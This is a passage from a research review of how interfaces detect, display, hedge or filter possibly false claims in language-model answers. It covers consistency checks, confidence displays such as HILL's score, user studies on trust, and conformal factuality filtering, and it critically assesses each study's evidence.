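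RELIC gets these alternatives by turning each claim into a question, such as "When did she die?", and searching every sample for the answer. A reader can also select a phrase that has no bar, and RELIC will propose a question about it. The reader can correct a claim by editing the text, and RELIC then compares the new version with the samples. A separate panel lists all the claims, but four of the ten people in the user study said they rarely used it.

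In that study, the participants used RELIC to check and correct a biography of Don Featherstone, the designer of the pink plastic flamingo. All ten edited the text more than once. Some made a doubtful detail vaguer instead of choosing an alternative. One changed "2007" to "2000s" because every alternative fell after 2000, and two shortened a birthplace to "Massachusetts". On seven-point scales, participants rated the system's ease of use 5.7 on average, but their confidence when using it only 4.6.

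Cheng and colleagues conclude that RELIC helps people verify text, but their study is weak evidence for this. It had a single task and no comparison group, and it measured opinions and behaviour, not how many errors people caught. It is also worrying that one participant felt comfortable on seeing all the orange bars turn blue, because blue only means that the edited text matches the other samples. If most samples contain the same error, a reader could replace a true statement with that error and see the bar turn blue.

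### What readers do with conflicting answers

A simpler design shows two or three complete answers and leaves the comparison to the reader. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son et al., 2024) tested this with 252 people in Britain and the United States. Participants first guessed which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then read one, two or three AI-generated passages. Each passage named either the United Kingdom, which is correct, or Germany. The study randomly assigned each person to one of 14 combinations of correct and incorrect passages. After reading, participants answered three comprehension questions and rated the AI's capacity.

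Disagreement between passages lowered readers' ratings of the AI's capacity by about 0.16 standard deviations. It raised comprehension by about 0.13 standard deviations after the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as the share of correct passages and which one came first. Without that adjustment, comprehension was similar whether or not the passages agreed. The benefit appeared with two passages but not with three. Lee and colleagues suggest that a third passage made the task too demanding, so people skimmed.

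People nearly always adopted the AI's answer when they read one passage or several that agreed. Of the 57 people whose first guess differed from that answer, 54 switched to it, including 18 of the 19 who had guessed correctly and then read only incorrect passages. When two of three passages agreed and the third differed, 38 of 54 people switched to the majority answer. The question used to measure switching asked for the main answer of the passages, so some people may have reported what they had read without believing it. The lower rate of switching therefore may not show less overreliance.

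The researchers ran simulations based on these data and recommend showing one answer when a model is more than 90% accurate and two when it is less accurate. This rule is very precise given that the data come from one question about one topic, with passages the researchers had edited to control where they differed. It is easier to believe the more general finding that people are less inclined to follow the AI when they see a contradiction.

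### Errors that every sample repeats

If all ten samples gave 1936 as the year Curie died, the false claim would have an agreement score of 1.0 and an entropy of 0. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They counted an error as self-consistent if the model's main answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUC between 0.36 and 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. Results around or below chance are expected, because the samples for a self-consistent error agree completely, while those for a right answer sometimes differ.

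In the same study, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. A consistency check can therefore catch a smaller share of a larger model's errors.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested GPT-5 on questions from the American law school admission test. On one official test of 77 questions, GPT-5 got two wrong and repeated both errors in all five samples. Its answers varied on two other questions that it got right, so flagging every disagreement would have produced two false alarms and caught no errors. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, taking the majority answer corrected 18 of roughly 28 errors. The paper calls this improvement negligible because accuracy rose by less than two percentage points, but 18 is a large share of the errors, which is what matters for an interface designed to find them.

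Agreement is less informative on very hard questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples often agreed on graduate-level science questions, but the majority answer in those cases was wrong 48% of the time. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cautions that these data came from runs submitted by students on a graduate course, without a record of the exact model versions. But *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) also finds that high agreement corresponds to an accuracy of only 42% to 83%, depending on the model and the test. A display that showed "90% likely to be correct" when nine of ten samples agreed would be badly calibrated on such questions.

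Showing the most common answer can be less accurate than showing a single sample. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, the most common answer among many samples will almost always be wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that majority voting lowered accuracy on 57% of 198 hard science problems for one small model and on 66% for another.

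Models that reason before answering make fewer errors, but their errors are more often the same. Althoubi ran two sizes of the open model Qwen3 with its reasoning mode switched on and off, which leaves the weights the same. On a set of mathematics problems, two wrong answers by the larger model to the same problem matched 30% of the time without reasoning and 49% with it. The rate rose in all ten comparisons across five sets of problems. Over the same comparisons, the share of problems for which fewer than half of the model's sampled answers were right fell from 37% to 14%. Users of a reasoning model will therefore see fewer errors, but the remaining ones will be harder to catch with a consistency check.

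### Comparing several models

Some chat products send one question to several models and show the answers side by side. This can expose an error that a single model would repeat every time, as long as the other models don't share it. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of the errors that the open model Qwen2.5-14B made consistently were also made consistently by the larger Llama-3.1-70B.

Other measurements are much less encouraging. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This isn't directly comparable to the 9.6% figure, which also counts questions that the second model answered correctly and comes from questions without fixed options. The 87% covers only models that failed, and they had few options to choose from. A second model probably helps most when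 it has information that the first one lacks, and much less on questions that mislead both.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that two models are more likely to share errors if they come from the same company or use the same architecture. Two closely related Llama models chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so showing answers from three leading models may provide less independent evidence than it appears to.

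The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of the Colombian law questions, compared with 91% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 chose the right answer on 98% of the questions, so a side-by-side display would nearly always have contained it. The reader would still have had to recognise it, and in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, most people who read three conflicting passages went with the majority.

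## How displayed confidence affects readers

An interface can show confidence as a number, a label such as "high confidence", a hedging phrase or a colour. It can score the whole answer, each reasoning step, each phrase or each word, and it can keep the score on screen or show it only after a click. People like many of these displays and tend to trust a system more when it has one. There is much less evidence that the displays help people reject false claims and accept true ones.

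### Numbers, labels, phrases and colours

In *HILL*, Leiser, Knaeble and colleagues (2024) compared several of these options before building an interface of the same name, short for "Hallucination Identifier for Large Language Models". Nine people thought aloud while trying three clickable mock-ups of ChatGPT. One mock-up had a green "HIGH" label in the corner of the answer, the second had a similar label without colour, and the third had a percentage. The participants then repeatedly picked the best and worst features from small groups. A feature gained a point for each "best" pick and lost one for each "worst" pick.

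The percentage scored 7 and the coloured label 6, but the plain label scored −21. One participant compared the coloured label to a traffic light. Marking doubtful passages with colour scored 14, while hedging phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure, but" came last in the same comparison with −17. Five participants complained that the hedges were not clearly marked, and two missed them altogether. Some participants mistook coloured underlining for a link or a spelling mistake. Seven of the nine saw no purpose in a standing disclaimer, because they already knew that the model could be wrong.

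With only nine people, the exact scores mean little, but readers plausibly notice colour more easily than a change in wording. A conspicuous cue is useful if it is right, but if it is wrong it will mislead more people than one they overlook.

Leiser and colleagues' finished tool always shows a percentage below the answer and highlights suspected errors in the text. Readers can click to open a list of sources or a panel explaining each suspected error. This keeps the answer readable, but readers who never click won't learn why the software marked a passage. Leiser and colleagues did not build the slider for setting a minimum confidence, though it was popular in the mock-up.

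### HILL's percentage

HILL sends the reader's question to ChatGPT, which at the time ran on GPT-3.5, and then makes further requests about the answer. ChatGPT suggests sources, rates the answer for political slant and commercial interest, lists errors and subjective statements, and gives the answer a mark out of 100 for accuracy. HILL scales each result to a number between 0 and 1 and combines them:

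score = 0.5 × accuracy + 0.3 × errors + 0.1 × sources + 0.05 × politics + 0.05 × commerce

The errors term starts at 1 and falls by 0.25 for each listed error. The sources term is 0.5 for one working link and rises by 0.1 for each additional link. Suppose ChatGPT gave the answer about Marie Curie an accuracy mark of 90, listed the false year of death as its only error and supplied one working link. If the politics and commerce terms were both 1, the score would be 0.45 + 0.225 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.825. The reader would see a score above 80% beside an answer in which the software had already found an error.

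Leiser and colleagues tested HILL on 128 questions, half of which had no correct answer in the accompanying text, often because of a false assumption in the question. The average score was 83.8 for right answers and 82.4 for wrong ones, so the score was almost useless for telling them apart. The highlights were more useful. They marked suspected errors in 24 of the 38 wrong answers, but also in 28 of the 90 right ones, so more than half of the highlighted answers were right.

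The 17 people who answered a survey nevertheless rated HILL's validity at 6.00 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.82 for plain ChatGPT, although ChatGPT writes HILL's answers. For drawing attention to possible hallucinations, they rated HILL at 6.71 and ChatGPT at 3.65. But they were less critical of statements that HILL presented as fact. Leiser and colleagues acknowledge that this could increase overreliance when HILL misses an error, as it did in 14 of the 38 wrong answers.

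Five other people watched videos of HILL and discussed them in interviews. One normally wouldn't recheck ChatGPT's answers on an unfamiliar subject, but would after seeing a low score. Another considered a score of 77% too low to rely on. Both responses would be sensible if the score measured how likely an answer is to be right, but using HILL's score this way would probably lead people to check right answers about as often as wrong ones.

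### Colouring every phrase

*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) tested displays that show where the errors are in an answer, in two experiments with 104 IBM employees each. The displays used the three styles from the first section (full colouring, colouring of low-scoring parts only, and printed numbers), each in a phrase-level and a word-level version.

For the first experiment, the researchers themselves wrote an answer about Beyoncé's films in which about half of the information was wrong. Participants saw it beside a source text that they were told to treat as correct, and rated the plain answer first and then the six displays. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the AI system was 2.63 for the plain answer and between 3.21 and 3.62 for the displays. The second experiment used a medical question and a question about human resources. Colouring every phrase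 raised trust from 2.75 to 3.67, and participants clearly preferred it, giving it an average rank of 2.56 out of seven. The average rank was 5.14 for plain text and 5.16 for printing a number beside every word.

The evidence that highlighting made the answers easier to check is less clear. Colouring every phrase raised the rating for ease of checking from 4.29 to 4.74 in the first experiment. In the second, the rating rose from 4.81 to 5.03, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Numbers beside every word lowered the rating to 3.57. The two answers in the second experiment had 17 and 39 marked words, compared with 10 in the first. Do and colleagues suggest that so many marks may have overwhelmed people.

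The rise in trust is hard to interpret because the answer was equally wrong in every display. It may still be welcome, because a system that marks its own errors deserves more trust than one that doesn't, and the question was about trust in the system, not in each statement. Do and colleagues also argue that the displays made trust more appropriate. Trust rose among people who had initially rated the answer as inaccurate, perhaps because the colours matched errors they had already found, and fell among those who had thought it accurate.

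However, this pattern could have arisen without any improvement in judgement. People who give an unusually high or low first rating tend to give a more moderate second one, whatever they see in between. The group that initially thought the answer accurate was also small, with 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second. The plain answer always came first, so some of the change may be due to the order. Participants did not have to decide which statements to accept, so the experiments could not show whether they made those decisions more accurately.

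The scores were also unrealistically accurate. The researchers assigned them by hand in the first experiment, and in the second, software computed them by comparing each part of the altered answer with the correct original. A real detector doesn't have the correct answer, so it would sometimes colour a false phrase green.

### What readers think "85% confident" means

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29. They showed them designs in which "85%" or "high confidence" appeared under an answer about a medicine. All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they had different ideas of what the percentage measured:

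- the probability that the answer is correct
- the share of the answer that is accurate
- the share of the answer that comes from the cited source
- a sign that the system has already checked the answer

Several people switched between these meanings within one interview, though the meanings can be very different. If each of the five claims about Curie independently had an 85% chance of being right, then on average 85% of them would be right. But the chance that the answer had no errors would be only 0.85⁵, or about 44%. If 85% is instead the share that comes from the source, it measures groundedness, not factuality.

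The belief that the system has already checked the answer is probably the most dangerous, because it gives the reader a reason not to check. One participant reasoned that a very confident system must have verified its answer and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". HILL's percentage fits none of the four meanings, because it combines an accuracy score with points for links and political neutrality.

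Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because a number seemed more exact, but some found percentages vague without an explanation of how the system had calculated them. Some would have accepted a label for a simple question. Many also wanted sources, to see the reason for the score. Interviewees could forgive a low score on a right answer but considered a high score on a wrong answer a serious failure. One said that such a failure would probably make them stop using AI.

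Warren and colleagues then surveyed 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. Of these, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health, compared with 59% for everyday matters such as recipes. But few people sought this information. Requesting a confidence rating and comparing several chatbots were the least common of the seven ways of checking in the survey. Only 14 people said they always verified answers, a much smaller share than the 38% that Ryser and colleagues found in their smaller survey. The surveys used different questions about checking, which may explain part of the difference.

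### An arbitrary label and a right answer had the same effect

The same researchers ran an experiment with 5,151 American chatbot users in June 2025. Each person spent at least 30 seconds viewing a screenshot of one question and its answer. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a medicine for high blood pressure. Each answer had a right and a wrong version. The wrong versions gave a daily watering schedule, an acceleration of 8 metres per second squared instead of 2, or a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

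Different groups saw different displays:

- no indicator
- a label for high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- source icons
- source icons with a sentence that suggested high or low confidence

The researchers chose the confidence level independently of whether the answer was right, so a wrong dose was as likely as a right one to get a high score.

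On a five-point scale, people who saw a confidence display rated the accuracy of right answers 3.77 on average and wrong answers 3.62. The average ratings were also 3.77 for answers marked as high confidence and 3.62 for those marked as low confidence. An arbitrary label therefore changed people's judgement about as much as whether the answer was right. The two effects appeared to be independent of each other, so a wrong answer marked as high confidence would have looked about as accurate as a right answer marked as low confidence.

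Both effects were small, at about a sixth of a standard deviation. The choice of display also made little difference. Trust was highest with simple labels and lowest with percentages, which the interviewees had preferred, but the difference was only 0.13 standard deviations. On several measures, the displays had no detectable effect compared with no display.

The researchers then told the participants whether the answer was right. Trust no longer differed between displays, and the difference in trust between right and wrong answers grew to nearly two standard deviations. But outside an experiment, readers usually aren't told whether an answer is right, so the display may continue to affect how much they trust it.

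Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen a high confidence score and by 0.41 among those who had seen a low one. Warren and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer cautious scores, because a confident error breaks an expectation that the display created. But a high score had also raised people's initial opinion of the answer, so the larger fall may only have removed that advantage and left both groups with similar trust.

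Readers trusted answers about medicine less than other answers, regardless of the display. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence displays also had weaker effects on medical answers, the topic for which people say they most want them. The evidence for a weaker effect is thin, because in the analysis of perceived accuracy, the effect of high or low confidence did not differ significantly between topics.

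Because the confidence levels were arbitrary, the experiment shows how strongly people respond to a score, but not whether an accurate score would help them. It also measured only opinions of one screenshot. Participants didn't act on an answer or choose whether to look something up, and people might pay more attention to a score if a decision depended on it.

### Hedges and highlighted code

Other experiments measured what people did with an answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, published in 2024, Kim, Liao and colleagues tested hedges in the model's own voice. According to Villavicencio and colleagues, "I'm not sure, but" reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but" was less effective despite its similar meaning. Designers who use hedges therefore have to test their exact wording as well as the confidence score that triggers them.

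A display should reduce reliance on wrong answers without making people reject right ones. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also made people reject more right answers. This result resembles the effect of the general warning in the first section, which led an imaginary reader to doubt both true and false claims.

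Token probabilities are a poor guide to errors in code too, because there are often many correct ways to write the next line. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, by Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, found that highlighting the code a programmer was likely to edit did help, according to Warren and colleagues' summary. Programmers finished their tasks faster with these highlights and preferred them. An earlier analysis by Agarwal and colleagues, which Do and colleagues cite, found no correlation between a model's confidence scores and programming errors.

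The successful highlights were based on a prediction about the programmer's next step. The equivalent for a factual answer would be to mark the claims that a reader would change after looking them up. A rare word or unusual phrase would then stay unmarked, even if the model assigned it a very low probability.

### Scores for answers, reasoning steps and words

Villavicencio and colleagues' own experiment compared scores for units of different sizes. The 192 participants lived in the United States, had used language models before and did not work in medicine. Each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with help from answers GPT-4o-mini had generated in advance. Half of these AI answers were wrong. Participants could click links in the answers or search Google in a panel on the same page.

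The text of the answers was the same for everyone. One group of 48 saw no score, and each of the other three groups of 48 saw one display:

- **Whole answer.** A red bar showed one percentage for uncertainty.
- **Reasoning step.** A diagram connected the central claim to arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.
- **Word.** Red shading marked uncertain words, and participants could set a threshold so that only the most uncertain ones stood out.

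Word-level shading raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. The other two displays had no significant effect on agreement. The table separates the results by whether the AI's answer was right or wrong.

| Display (Villavicencio and colleagues) | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Difference | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points | 65.7% |
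| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points | 61.7% |
| Reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points | 64.6% |
| Word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points | 64.8% |

With word-level shading, people agreed with both right and wrong answers about six percentage points more often. Because half of the AI's answers were right, the extra correct decisions and the extra mistakes cancelled out. The whole-answer bar seems to have made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but neither its effect on accuracy nor its effect on how much more often people agreed with right answers than wrong ones was statistically significant.

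An experiment with a more accurate AI could have made the shading look like a success. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had agreed with its right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, their accuracy would have been about 84% with shading and 79% without it. This gain would have come from agreeing with the AI more often, as people might after being told to trust it, and they would have been no better at spotting errors.

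The reasoning diagram led people to check less. They clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, down from 55.7%, and searched the web on 24.7%, down from 34.2%. The exact size of the fall in clicks is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives click rates for the diagram of 11.8% on right answers and 20.4% on wrong ones, which cannot average 31.8%. Consistent with the logs, the diagram group said more often than the group without scores that they had relied on the AI.

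Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram in place of outside checking. It looked like an analysis of the evidence, with arguments on both sides, but the model had produced all of it. The group checked less even though their confidence in their final answers fell from 4.25 to 3.96 on a five-point scale.

Less checking did not noticeably reduce accuracy, perhaps because the questions were so hard that checking often failed. One participant reported verifying carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of the questions right. Skipping a web search would probably reduce accuracy more on questions that a search can answer in seconds, such as the year Curie died.

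These results don't isolate the effect of the unit being scored. The word scores came from token probabilities, whereas the model stated the scores for answers and reasoning steps in text. The researchers then adjusted the step scores. The displays also looked different. Villavicencio and colleagues defend these differences as realistic, because each level calls for its own scoring method and visual form. But token probabilities, red shading or the small size of the unit could explain why word-level scores raised agreement.

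The scores may also have been too poor to help anyone. The researchers did not calibrate them, and they chose questions to balance right and wrong answers as well as high and low uncertainty. If high uncertainty was equally common among right and wrong answers, the scores could not have helped even an attentive reader decide which answers to reject.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Trust and preference ratings cannot show whether a display improves judgement, because both can rise when a display simply makes people comfortable. A better measure is the one in the "Difference" column above:

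difference = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

How well readers judge answers can be measured as the percentage of right answers they accept minus the percentage of wrong answers they accept. This difference is 100 points for a perfect judge and 0 for someone who accepts everything, rejects everything or decides by tossing a coin. A display that raises trust equally for right and wrong answers leaves the difference unchanged.

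The same measure works for a detector. If readers rejected every flagged answer and accepted the rest, their difference would equal the share of wrong answers that the detector flags minus the share of right answers that it flags. For HILL's highlights, that is 63% − 31%, or 32 points. People in the medical experiment who saw no score had a difference of 31 points. The comparison is rough because the questions were different, but it suggests that obeying a detector like HILL's may be no better than using one's own judgement.

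*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports both improvement and harm in one experiment, which used a puzzle instead of factual questions. A person describes a puzzle piece, and an AI that cannot see the finished pattern picks one of 24 pieces and replies. The 210 participants, all living in Britain, read recorded exchanges from that person's point of view and chose whether to accept each of the AI's moves, undo it, request an explanation or give a clearer instruction. The AI had picked the right piece in 36% of the moves.

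One group saw the AI's original messages, which were often vague, and another saw the same messages together with the AI's board. The other three groups saw messages that described the chosen piece exactly. The first of these three saw no hedges. For the second, the researchers added hedges to about half of the moves they knew to be wrong. For the third, they added the same hedges wherever the model's own estimates showed high uncertainty.

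| Message (Poelitz and colleagues) | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 points |
| With description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 points |
| With description and hedges on known errors | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 points |
| With description and hedges from the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 points |
| Original, with the board visible | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 points |

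Hedges placed on known errors greatly reduced people's acceptance of wrong moves and had little effect on their acceptance of right ones. When the model's uncertainty estimates determined where the same hedges appeared, people were worse at telling right moves from wrong ones than when they saw a description alone. The estimates had an AUC of 0.5 on these moves, no better than chance, so hedges appeared on right and wrong moves alike and people rejected many right moves.

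No real interface can place hedges as the researchers did, because that requires knowing the answer. The result is best read as an estimate of what an excellent detector could achieve. It also shows that people can use a warning well, so the disappointing results elsewhere may be due as much to poor scores as to inattentive readers. However, Poelitz and colleagues asked people what they would do with a recorded move rather than observing them in a live exchange.

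Even a good confidence score may not help a reader who cannot act on it. Poelitz and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which people accepted more of an AI's recommendations when its confidence was high than when it was low. Their decisions did not improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. Similarly, a reader who sees a warning beside "1936" but doesn't know when Curie died can only guess or look it up.

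In the puzzle, the description raised the difference from about 1 point to 21.5 without any confidence score. People knew which piece they had asked for, so they could compare it with the description. Someone asking about Curie's death doesn't already know the answer, so they would need a reliable source to compare it with.

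## Removing or hiding doubtful claims

An interface can use scores to remove doubtful claims before anyone reads them, instead of showing the scores. The simplest filter keeps every claim that scores above a threshold. With the agreement scores from the Marie Curie example, a threshold of 0.5 removes only the false date of death (0.3), while 0.8 also removes the true claim about her professorship (0.7). Someone who knows the facts can see that 0.5 is better here, but the software needs a threshold for answers that nobody has checked.

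### Choosing the threshold

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, calculate the threshold from a tolerance for error. Their method, conformal factuality, applies a statistical technique called conformal prediction to text. The designer first chooses α, the share of answers that may contain a false claim after filtering. The method then has five steps:

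1. Collect n questions like the ones users will ask, generate an answer to each, split the answers into claims, and have people mark each claim as true or false. These are the calibration answers.
2. Score every claim, for example by its agreement score.
3. For each calibration answer, find the lowest safe threshold, which is the lowest value at which all the claims scoring above it are true. This equals the score of the highest-scoring false claim, so for the Curie answer it is 0.3. An answer without false claims gets the lowest possible threshold.
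4. Sort these n thresholds from lowest to highest and take the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
5. In every new answer, keep only the claims that score above that value.

With 19 calibration answers and α = 0.1, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the two highest safe thresholds are 0.8 and 0.9, the 18th smallest is 0.8, and the filter removes the date and the professorship from the Curie answer.

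This works because the new answer's lowest safe threshold, though unknown, can be ranked with the 19 old ones. If all 20 questions come from the same pool in random order, the new answer's threshold is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. A false claim can get through only if this threshold is above 0.8, which means it ranks 19th or 20th. The chance of that is 2 in 20, or 10%.

The number of calibration answers limits how strict the target can be. For a target of 99%, k would be 20, but there are only 19 values. The designer would need at least 99 calibration answers.

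### What the guarantee covers

The result is a lower limit on a probability:

P(every claim left in the answer is true) ≥ 1 − α

The 90% figure is an average over random draws of the calibration questions and the new question, so the filtered Curie answer does not necessarily have a 90% chance of being free of errors. For example, if half of the questions are easy, the filtered answers could be free of errors 99% of the time on the easy half and 81% of the time on the hard half, and the average would still be 90%. The guarantee also requires the questions to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, as when they are all drawn at random from one pool.

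The average also covers every calibration set a designer might have drawn, but a real product uses only one. Mohri and Hashimoto split 50 labelled answers in half 1,000 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. The share of error-free answers was close to the target on average, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across splits. Part of this variation comes from the small test halves, but a designer with 25 labelled answers could still miss the target by a wide margin.

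A single false claim makes the whole answer count as a failure, so the guarantee is stricter than it sounds. But it is also very lenient towards empty answers, which count as successes because they contain no false claims. A tool could therefore meet a 90% target by deleting 90% of its answers at random and leaving the rest unchanged.

### How much of the answer survives

How much text the filter removes depends on how well the scores rank true claims above false ones. Mohri and Hashimoto tested GPT-4 on 50 questions from each of three sets, using a version of the agreement score with five extra answers per question. For biographies, filtering raised the share of answers without a false claim from about 25% to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. On real Google queries and on competition mathematics, about 75% of the answers were free of errors before filtering. Filtering raised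 this by roughly 15 percentage points and removed about a quarter of the claims for the queries and a tenth for the mathematics.

At the 80% target, most of the biographies lost about half of their claims. One about the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy kept his career at *The Globe and Mail* but lost his date of birth and a claim about award nominations. Another answer had listed four people called John Estes and noted that the question was ambiguous. After filtering, only a blues guitarist was left. Everything in the filtered text may be true, but a reader looking for the American football player of the same name would not find him there.

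Near-empty answers become a serious problem at stricter targets. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the method on answers written with access to a reference text. They measured how often the filter kept any claims and whether the remaining text contained enough to answer the question. At high targets, the filter kept few of the true claims with every scoring method they used. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the same trade-off for answers based on several rounds of searching.

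Larger models did not reliably score claims better. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a small model trained to judge whether a text supports a claim matched or outperformed large language models prompted for a score, using less than a hundredth of the computation. Such a score measures whether the text supports the claim (groundedness), not whether the claim is true (factuality).

### Chains of reasoning

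Deleting a sentence from a biography usually leaves the rest intelligible, but deleting a step from a calculation can break later steps that depend on it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a problem about points on a straight line. The solution works out the slope in two ways and sets the results equal. The original filter deleted the second result but kept the step that begins "Setting these equal", so there was nothing left to set equal to the first.

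One version of the filter requires each remaining step to follow from the question, accepted knowledge and earlier steps. GPT-4o draws a graph linking each claim to the claims it depends on. When the filter removes a claim, it also removes everything that depends on it. The calibration is much the same, except that it selects the strictness at which the whole remaining chain is sound.

On competition mathematics, this produced sound chains in 90% of answers while keeping close to 80% of the claims, or in 85% of answers while keeping nearly 90% of the claims. But a sound chain can end before it reaches the solution. At the 90% target, only 64% of the error-free outputs contained the correct final answer, the same share as with the original filter.

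The model can also use the filtered chain to try the question again. Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave it the chain with the original question and asked it to fill in the gaps. With a filter set to a 95% target, the error rate fell from 28% to 10%. It fell only to 26% with chains from the original filter, presumably because missing steps left the model less to build on.

The graphs suit mathematics better than biography. When the researchers tried to draw them for biographies, the results were nonsensical and some claims depended on each other in a circle. The facts in the Curie answer don't follow from one another, so the original filter fits them better.

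### Thresholds that depend on the question

A single threshold can be too strict for some subjects and too lax for others. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) tested the original method on eight subjects, with a target of 80% of answers free of errors. With the small open model Mistral 7B, the method left 85.6% of answers about inventions free of errors, but only 73.3% of answers about landmarks. With Gemma-3 12B, it left only 65.1% of answers about artworks free of errors.

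The method splits the calibration data in two. A small neural network learns from the first part to predict, based on the question, how strict the threshold should be. The software then adjusts every claim's score by this prediction and uses the second part to choose one cut-off for the adjusted scores. Poor predictions make the results less balanced between subjects but don't affect the overall guarantee. For Mistral, the figure was 81.0% for inventions and 79.0% for landmarks, and the average distance from the target across the eight subjects fell from 3.6 percentage points to 0.9.

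However, both methods removed over 80% of all claims. The adaptive version removed 82.0% of Mistral's correct claims and the original removed 82.2%, which left fewer than four claims per answer on average. This is far worse than the result of Mohri and Hashimoto, who kept half at the same target. The comparison is loose, because Rubashevskii and colleagues used much smaller models and scored claims by token probabilities. Still, it shows that two filters with the same 80% guarantee can leave half of an answer or a fifth of it, so a designer can infer little from the target alone.

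### New models and new kinds of error

The guarantee fails if the new questions or answers differ from the calibration data. Chen and colleagues calibrated a filter on claims by GPT-4 and applied it to answers by the open model Qwen3-4B. The share of error-free answers fell below the target in some tests, particularly at strict targets, and the drop was largest in mathematics. A product can have the same problem whenever the model's supplier updates it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Luna.

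The researchers also replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. The more they replaced, the further the filter fell short of its target. Adding similar falsehoods to the calibration data brought the filter back to its target but left many more answers empty. The scores did not separate the planted errors from the true claims, so the filter could exclude the errors only by removing nearly everything.

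### Making a claim vaguer

Deletion discards the whole claim even when only one detail is doubtful. Deleting the false claim "died in 1936", for example, also removes the true information that the person died in the 1930s. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) presents a method that automatically replaces doubtful claims with less specific ones. The model outputs a confidence score for each claim. For every claim that scores below a threshold, it writes increasingly less specific versions, ending with no claim at all, and scores each one. The software picks the most specific version above the threshold, and the model then combines the selected claims into a new text.

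To compare this with deletion, the researchers needed a measure of how much a claim tells the reader:

information = 1 − log(number of things that fit the claim) ÷ log(number of things of that type)

The database Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, including 20,313 born in London and 135,340 born in England. These counts give "born in London" an information score of about 0.39 and "born in England" a score of about 0.28. Replacing the city with the country therefore keeps roughly 70% of the information that deleting the claim would lose.

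Goren and colleagues tested both methods on five models and compared the share of unsupported claims when each method kept the same amount of information. On average, making doubtful claims vaguer gave a share about 21% lower than deleting them for biographies, and 13% lower for questions on a wide range of subjects. Making claims vaguer still depends on the model's stated confidence, so a date such as 1936 stays if the model reports high confidence in it.

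The designer can also calibrate the threshold to a target share of wrong claims, instead of a target share of answers with any error. This suits long answers better, because one wrong claim among fifty would otherwise count as a complete failure. In repeated tests, the actual share of wrong claims was usually close to the target. Mohri and Hashimoto had tried a related, looser requirement, that only a certain fraction of the remaining claims be true, but found little benefit.

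Another way to limit lost information is to guarantee keeping the important content. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, 2025) does this for summaries made of sentences copied from a document. The user sets an error rate and a minimum share of important sentences to keep, and people mark the important sentences in the calibration documents. A doctor and a hospital administrator could mark different sentences in the same notes and get different thresholds for keeping a sentence. In a chatbot's answer, though, a guarantee to keep important claims can conflict with a guarantee to remove doubtful ones, for example if the year of Curie's death is both important and doubtful.

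### Hiding compared with highlighting

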